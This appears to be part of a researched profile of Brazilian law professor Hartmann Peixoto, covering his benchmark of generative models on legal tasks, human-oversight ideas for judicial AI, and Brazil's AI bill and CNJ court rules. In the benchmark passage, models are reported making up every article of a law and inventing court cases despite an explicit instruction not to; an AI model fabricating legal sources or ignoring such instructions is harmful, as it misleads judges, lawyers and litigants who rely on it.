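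The two rightly present these results as hypotheses, because they assigned the points themselves and did not test any software. Some scores are odd. The nineteen also include settling how to interpret the law and making case law consistent, which many lawyers would call critical analysis.

They also define AI in terms of support, as systems that reproduce part of human cognitive activity in order to support a human action. Such a system needs a dataset, a combination of algorithms and measurable results. They call this the "Lego" concept because the pieces make sense only when they fit together. They expect some readers to find the emphasis on support merely semantic, but argue that it changes the effects of the technology. That may be true of what their own laboratory builds, but a court that is short of money can use the same program to replace staff, even if its makers describe it as support.

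Between January and March 2025, Pádua and Hartmann Peixoto tested 15 generative models on six legal tasks. Pádua, who works for the Paraná state court and has drafted about 15,000 decisions, scored the results from 0 for no answer to 5 for an excellent one. The averages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Quote articles of a law | 1.9 | 5 |
| Apply rules supplied with the question | 1.7 | 3 |
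| Apply legal principles | 2.2 | 4 |
| Argue a hard case | 3.1 | 4 |
| Find the reason behind a precedent | 3.3 | 5 |
| Summarise a case and the relevant law | 3.1 | 5 |

When asked to quote a law on tax collection, Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned full marks, while DeepSeek R1 made up every article. In the second task, the models were given the rules on lawyers' fees, but none scored above 3. The best ones followed the wording of the code but missed a point from case law that a claimant who wins less than requested for moral damages does not count as having partly lost. In the last task, three models invented court cases despite an instruction in capital letters not to.

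Pádua and Hartmann Peixoto argue that, paradoxically, the models are poor stores of existing legal knowledge but can create new arguments. The scores for hard cases support this. The scores for legal principles support it only weakly, since their average is barely higher than the average for quoting a law, partly because two models gave no answer. One person's marks are also a weak basis for comparing models, and these models are now well out of date. The more durable advice is to connect a model to a reliable collection of legal texts, so that it can look up a law instead of reconstructing it from memory.

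They rely on Pádua's theory of a "double channel of correction" for control. A person and an AI system exchange proposals and correct each other in at least one round. The person decides when to stop and must then justify the result, including why they accepted or rejected the system's proposals. The proposals must also go on record. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat had already asked in 2023 for an explanation of what the system had done. Here the judge must also explain what he or she did with its proposals.

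His basic view has not changed, but he now thinks AI can support more kinds of work. In 2023 he and Bonat expected critical analysis to protect legal work from GPTs. Two years later he and Pádua found the models better at arguing hard cases and analysing precedents than at applying a plain rule, which nearly reverses that expectation. They now describe the best models as increasingly indispensable to lawyers and judges. There was some continuity, since he and Bonat had already warned in 2023 that GPTs were unreliable where facts had to be precise. Pádua and Hartmann Peixoto also write that the 2019 book predicted tools that draft petitions, search precedents and propose rulings, though Hartmann Peixoto is partly judging his own foresight.

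This idea of support does not cover the tailored political arguments he discussed at Alicante in 2026, because the software's output reaches voters without going through a judge or clerk.

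## What part has he played in the debate on Brazil's AI bill?

Hartmann Peixoto has no known public position on PL 2338/2023, the bill for a general Brazilian law on AI. His documented part in writing AI rules was in the judiciary, as a member of the CNJ's 2019 working group. The bill matters to his work because its rules on high-risk systems could apply to tools like Victor.

### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber

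In 2022 the Senate appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a text that could replace several earlier AI bills. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Mendes and another member, Ana Frazão, taught law at UnB, but Hartmann Peixoto was not a member. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the commission's draft as a bill in May 2023.

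A temporary Senate committee then worked on the text, with Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. It held 14 public hearings and added parts of seven other bills to the text, according to Correio Braziliense's *Marco legal da inteligência artificial busca estabelecer regras para a tecnologia* (2025). Layla Abdo, who chaired the national bar association's committee on AI, told the newspaper that senators had proposed more than 240 amendments. The Senate passed the revised text in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

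A special committee of the Chamber held hearings in 2025. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he would work for a committee vote by 9 June, and PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) reported that he expected the Chamber to vote by the end of the month. On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week. The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). Such an understanding would help because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate.

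By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). At the start of October the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). It was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) described its requirement that AI developers pay rights holders. The parliamentary term ends in January 2027, but the bill can carry over because the Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills when it shelves unfinished business.

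The Senate's AI bill would create a national system for regulating AI, known as SIA, coordinated by the data protection authority. The federal government has proposed a second bill to set up the same system, according to Empresas & Negócios (2026). Under Brazil's Constitution, only the president can propose laws that give federal agencies new duties, so the government probably proposed its bill to protect SIA from a challenge in court.

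### Risk tiers and the courts

The original bill and the Senate's version both have three tiers. They ban a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour to decide which public services they can use. High-risk systems are allowed but carry extra duties, including documentation, testing, human oversight and an assessment of their impact on people's rights. All other systems have lighter obligations.

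The two versions differ considerably on courts. Article 17 of the original, *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), lists the administration of justice as high-risk, including systems that help judicial authorities investigate facts and apply the law. It makes no exception for office work.

Senators narrowed this in article 14 of the text they passed. Under that article, software that helps a judge establish facts or apply the law is high-risk only when it poses a risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law. Senators also excluded systems that assist with administrative acts and activities. Another exception, which also applies outside the courts, covers software that performs a narrow procedural task or serves as an intermediate step without influencing or determining a decision.

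The classification also has more consequences in the Senate's version. Pacheco's text gave everyone affected by an AI system the right to an explanation of its decision, and the right to contest decisions with legal effects or a significant impact. The senators kept a general right for people to know when they are dealing with AI, but reserved explanation, contestation and human review for people affected by high-risk systems. If a court tool falls outside that tier, a litigant may learn that the court used it but have no right under the bill to know why it produced its result.

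### His own record

Hartmann Peixoto was not a listed speaker at the Senate committee's hearings of 19 October and 1 November 2023. He is also not on Data Privacy Brasil's (2025) list of speakers at the Chamber's hearings, although that study leaves out the regional and international seminars that the Chamber began on 10 October 2025. Senado Federal minutes of the jurists' commission's hearings list four people for the panel on bias and discrimination and four more for the panel on civil liability, and he is not among them.

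These absences do not prove that he stayed out of the debate. It is unclear whether he spoke at the May 2022 panel on transparency and explainability, the one closest to his work, or at later Senate hearings, such as the one on risk classification on 1 July 2024, listed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024). He may also have advised somebody privately, as professors often do.

Three other people with similar names appear in sources on the bill, and their roles could easily be attributed to Hartmann Peixoto by mistake. The jurists' commission invited Ivar Hartmann, a different law professor, in April 2022. Senator Fabiano Contarato appears throughout the Senate committee's minutes. Correio Braziliense quotes Fabiano Carvalho, head of the technology company Ikhon, who spoke in favour of the bill and said that regulation would organise the technology without preventing its development.

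His general writing on regulation does not show what he thinks of the bill. In 2023 he and Bonat rejected a moratorium on AI, but that is compatible with supporting a risk-based law. They also asked for explanations that a competent human authority can audit, which is closer to Pacheco's broad right to an explanation than to the Senate's narrower one. But they were setting out a standard for legal AI, and they may not have wanted Congress to make it law. At Alicante in 2026 he called for regulation of tailored political persuasion, which is a separate issue from judges' use of AI.

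In 2023 he also supervised a master's dissertation on the responsive regulation of AI. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed the theory of responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with advice and persuasion and moves to warnings, fines and finally suspension only if a company keeps breaking the rules. The threat of the harsher steps is meant to make the gentler ones work. The dissertation's conclusions are the student's, and Hartmann Peixoto may not share them.

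Responsive regulation theory is clearly relevant to the bill, whose penalties also range from a warning through fines to the suspension of a system. In *Atuação Parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA*, Dalmoro looked for elements of the theory in four versions of the text: Pacheco's original, Gomes's first report, the committee's final report and the version the Senate passed. Hartmann Peixoto did not co-write that article, so it is no better guide to his opinion.

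### The CNJ's rules

The CNJ set rules for AI in the courts in 2020, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Under its Resolution 332, courts had to tell users when a service relied on AI, and a judge had to be able to review anything the software proposed. If developers found discriminatory bias in a model and could not remove it, the court had to stop using the model. When software helped draft a decision, developers had to give priority to techniques that could explain the steps leading to the result.

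In criminal cases, the CNJ discouraged the use of AI, especially for predicting decisions, but made an exception for tools that help calculate sentences or that classify and sort files to manage a court's caseload. Software like Victor fits the second part of that exception well.

Resolution 615 replaced these rules in March 2025 and introduced risk tiers. The CNJ banned, among other things, systems that prevent human review and systems that use personal traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It classed tools as high-risk if they evaluate evidence, interpret facts as crimes or reach conclusions on how a rule or precedent applies to the facts of a case. Courts must assess the impact of these tools and keep monitoring them. Low-risk uses include carrying out routine procedural acts, grouping cases and detecting relevant precedents, as long as a person stays in charge.

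Hartmann Peixoto's commentary on Resolution 332 came out almost three years before Pacheco introduced the bill, so it is not a comment on the bill. He has made no known public comment on Resolution 615. The resolution's distinction between finding a precedent and deciding that it applies resembles his own distinction between supporting a judge and replacing one, but this does not show that he influenced the wording.

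### Would a tool like Victor be high-risk?

The classifications below apply the rules to a hypothetical program that labels documents and suggests themes as Victor does, with an analyst checking each suggestion. They are not Hartmann Peixoto's opinion, and a regulator or court could read the rules differently.

| Rules | Labelling documents | Suggesting a theme |
|---|---|---|
| Bill as introduced | Probably high-risk | High-risk |
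| Bill as the Senate passed it | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| CNJ Resolution 615 | Low-risk | Low-risk while a person checks it |

Under Pacheco's text, theme suggestion is easier to classify than document labelling. The theme determines which STF ruling governs the appeal, so software that suggests it helps a judicial authority apply the law. Labelling a document as an *agravo* or a *sentença* helps much less, but it is still part of the administration of justice, and the original list has no exception for clerical work. A court could argue, perhaps successfully, that Pacheco never meant to cover filing, but the wording favours the opposite reading.

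Under the Senate's text, labelling documents is both an administrative activity and a narrow procedural task, and either exception would take it out of the high-risk tier. The theme suggestion is harder to exempt as an intermediate step with no influence on the decision, because the analyst may accept a wrong theme. But to be high-risk, the suggestion would also have to endanger individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law. A wrong theme in a dispute over a pension or a tax debt would hardly do that, however much it harmed the person concerned.

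Criminal appeals are the difficult case. If a prisoner's appeal raises a new constitutional question, but the program attaches it to an old theme and nobody notices, the prisoner could spend longer in jail. Individual freedom is clearly at stake, but a court might say that one misfiled appeal does not threaten the democratic rule of law. The Senate's wording joins these two conditions with "and". If regulators read them separately, the same program could be high-risk for criminal themes but not for others.

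Resolution 615 is clearer, since it lists both grouping cases and detecting precedents as low-risk. The program would move towards the high-risk tier if the court dropped the analyst's check and treated the suggested theme as a conclusion about which precedent applies.

The STF ruled in 2005 that the CNJ has no authority over it, so neither resolution binds the STF in its use of Victor, though the court can choose to follow them. Both resolutions apply to state courts, including the one in Roraima for which Hartmann Peixoto's team built Mandamus. Proposing a routine order for staff to check would most likely be low-risk under Resolution 615. Only Congress could impose a binding classification on Victor, and with the Senate's wording, the bill would give most people whose appeals Victor sorts no right to an explanation of the theme it suggested.
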